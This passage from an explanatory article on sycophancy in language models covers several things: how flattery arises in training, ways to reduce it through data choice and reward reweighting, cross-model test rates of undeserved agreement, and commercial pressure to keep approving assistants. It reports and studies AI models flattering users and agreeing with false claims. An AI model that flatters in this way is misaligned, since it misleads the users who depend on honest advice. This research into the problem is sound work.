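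*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also warns that reducing sycophancy in a finished model may make the model less responsive to context in general, because sycophancy is closely connected with the ability to learn from a prompt. The researchers found and deleted a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise argues that methods against sycophancy should preserve the ability to update.

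A developer can check for this damage by also testing cases where the user is right. As Yang and colleagues explain, SycEval counts the correct answers a model abandons separately from the wrong answers it corrects under pressure. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on the first measure but keep all its mistakes. If training lowers both rates equally, it has made the model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. A model that had become better at judging objections would abandon fewer correct answers and still accept valid corrections.

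### Choosing earlier training data

Changing the reward in preference training may come too late if the model already flatters people by then. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should address sycophancy throughout training, beginning with the text used to train the base model and the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning. They measured when sycophancy appears, but did not test whether training a model on cleaner data would reduce it.

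Removing suspicious examples may not be enough. In Blank and colleagues' work on OLMo 3's preference data, filtering barely helped, but reversing which teacher model counted as better nearly eliminated the behavior. Testing the models that write the training answers may therefore work better than looking for flattery in the answers themselves. However, the least sycophantic teacher may be worse at everything else; in OLMo 3's case, it was the much smaller model.

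Developers can also add training data in which users' opinions are unrelated to the truth. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work that reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning on synthetic examples. For instance, a developer could take true and false statements, attach a user's opinion to each at random, and give the correct verdict as the example answer. A model trained on these examples can't predict the verdict from the opinion. But if it learns that users' opinions are never informative, it will ignore them even when they are informative.

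For preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how often raters prefer agreement on different kinds of claims, and giving more weight to cases where correction is needed. As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of users' claims are valid, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 65% of the time when a claim is valid and 45% of the time when it isn't. Raters then prefer the agreeing answer in 63% of all comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones will score agreement about 0.53 higher than correction, even though raters prefer correction 55% of the time when the user is wrong.

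Giving equal weight to valid and invalid claims reduces agreement's share to 55% and its advantage to 0.20. Eliminating the advantage would require giving invalid claims 75% of the weight. But the reward model would then no longer favor agreement with users who are right, so the assistant might contradict or qualify correct claims more often. Reweighting can limit the harm when a reward model doesn't recognize valid claims, but it isn't a substitute for recognizing them.

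### Current models and the cost of losing users

No company commented directly on the study of approving chatbots that *Science* published in March 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work to reduce sycophancy. Training rewards seem to be part of that work. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a document that describes the withdrawal of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and a training reward aimed at sycophancy.

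Independent tests show very large differences between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages to invite undeserved agreement and tested 14 models on them, with no profile or earlier conversation added. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The test included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and some of Anthropic's Claude models were close to zero. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it.

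Such wide variation suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy a lot, though it doesn't show which methods worked. A low rate is not enough to show good judgment, because every message in this test deserved some challenge and a model that contradicted everyone would also score close to 0%. To tell an honest assistant from a contrary one, researchers would need to give the same models a matching set of valid claims and count how often they objected. Instructions to be less sycophantic can make a model too contrary, as they did with GPT-4.1 in personal disputes.

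A company that succeeds in reducing ingratiation may still lose customers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that participants were more willing to return to an approving adviser. Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit from the extra use while users bear most of the risk. They also note that OpenAI faced a backlash from people who had come to depend on GPT-4o.

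This drawback probably depends on how soon users find out whether the advice was good. In the simulated shop, the chatbot trained on hindsight earned better ratings only after customers learned the outcome. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to a brother may never find out so clearly, and might switch to an assistant that takes their side. If a developer trains its model to disagree in such cases but then chooses between versions by how often users come back, it could easily discard the version that disagrees.
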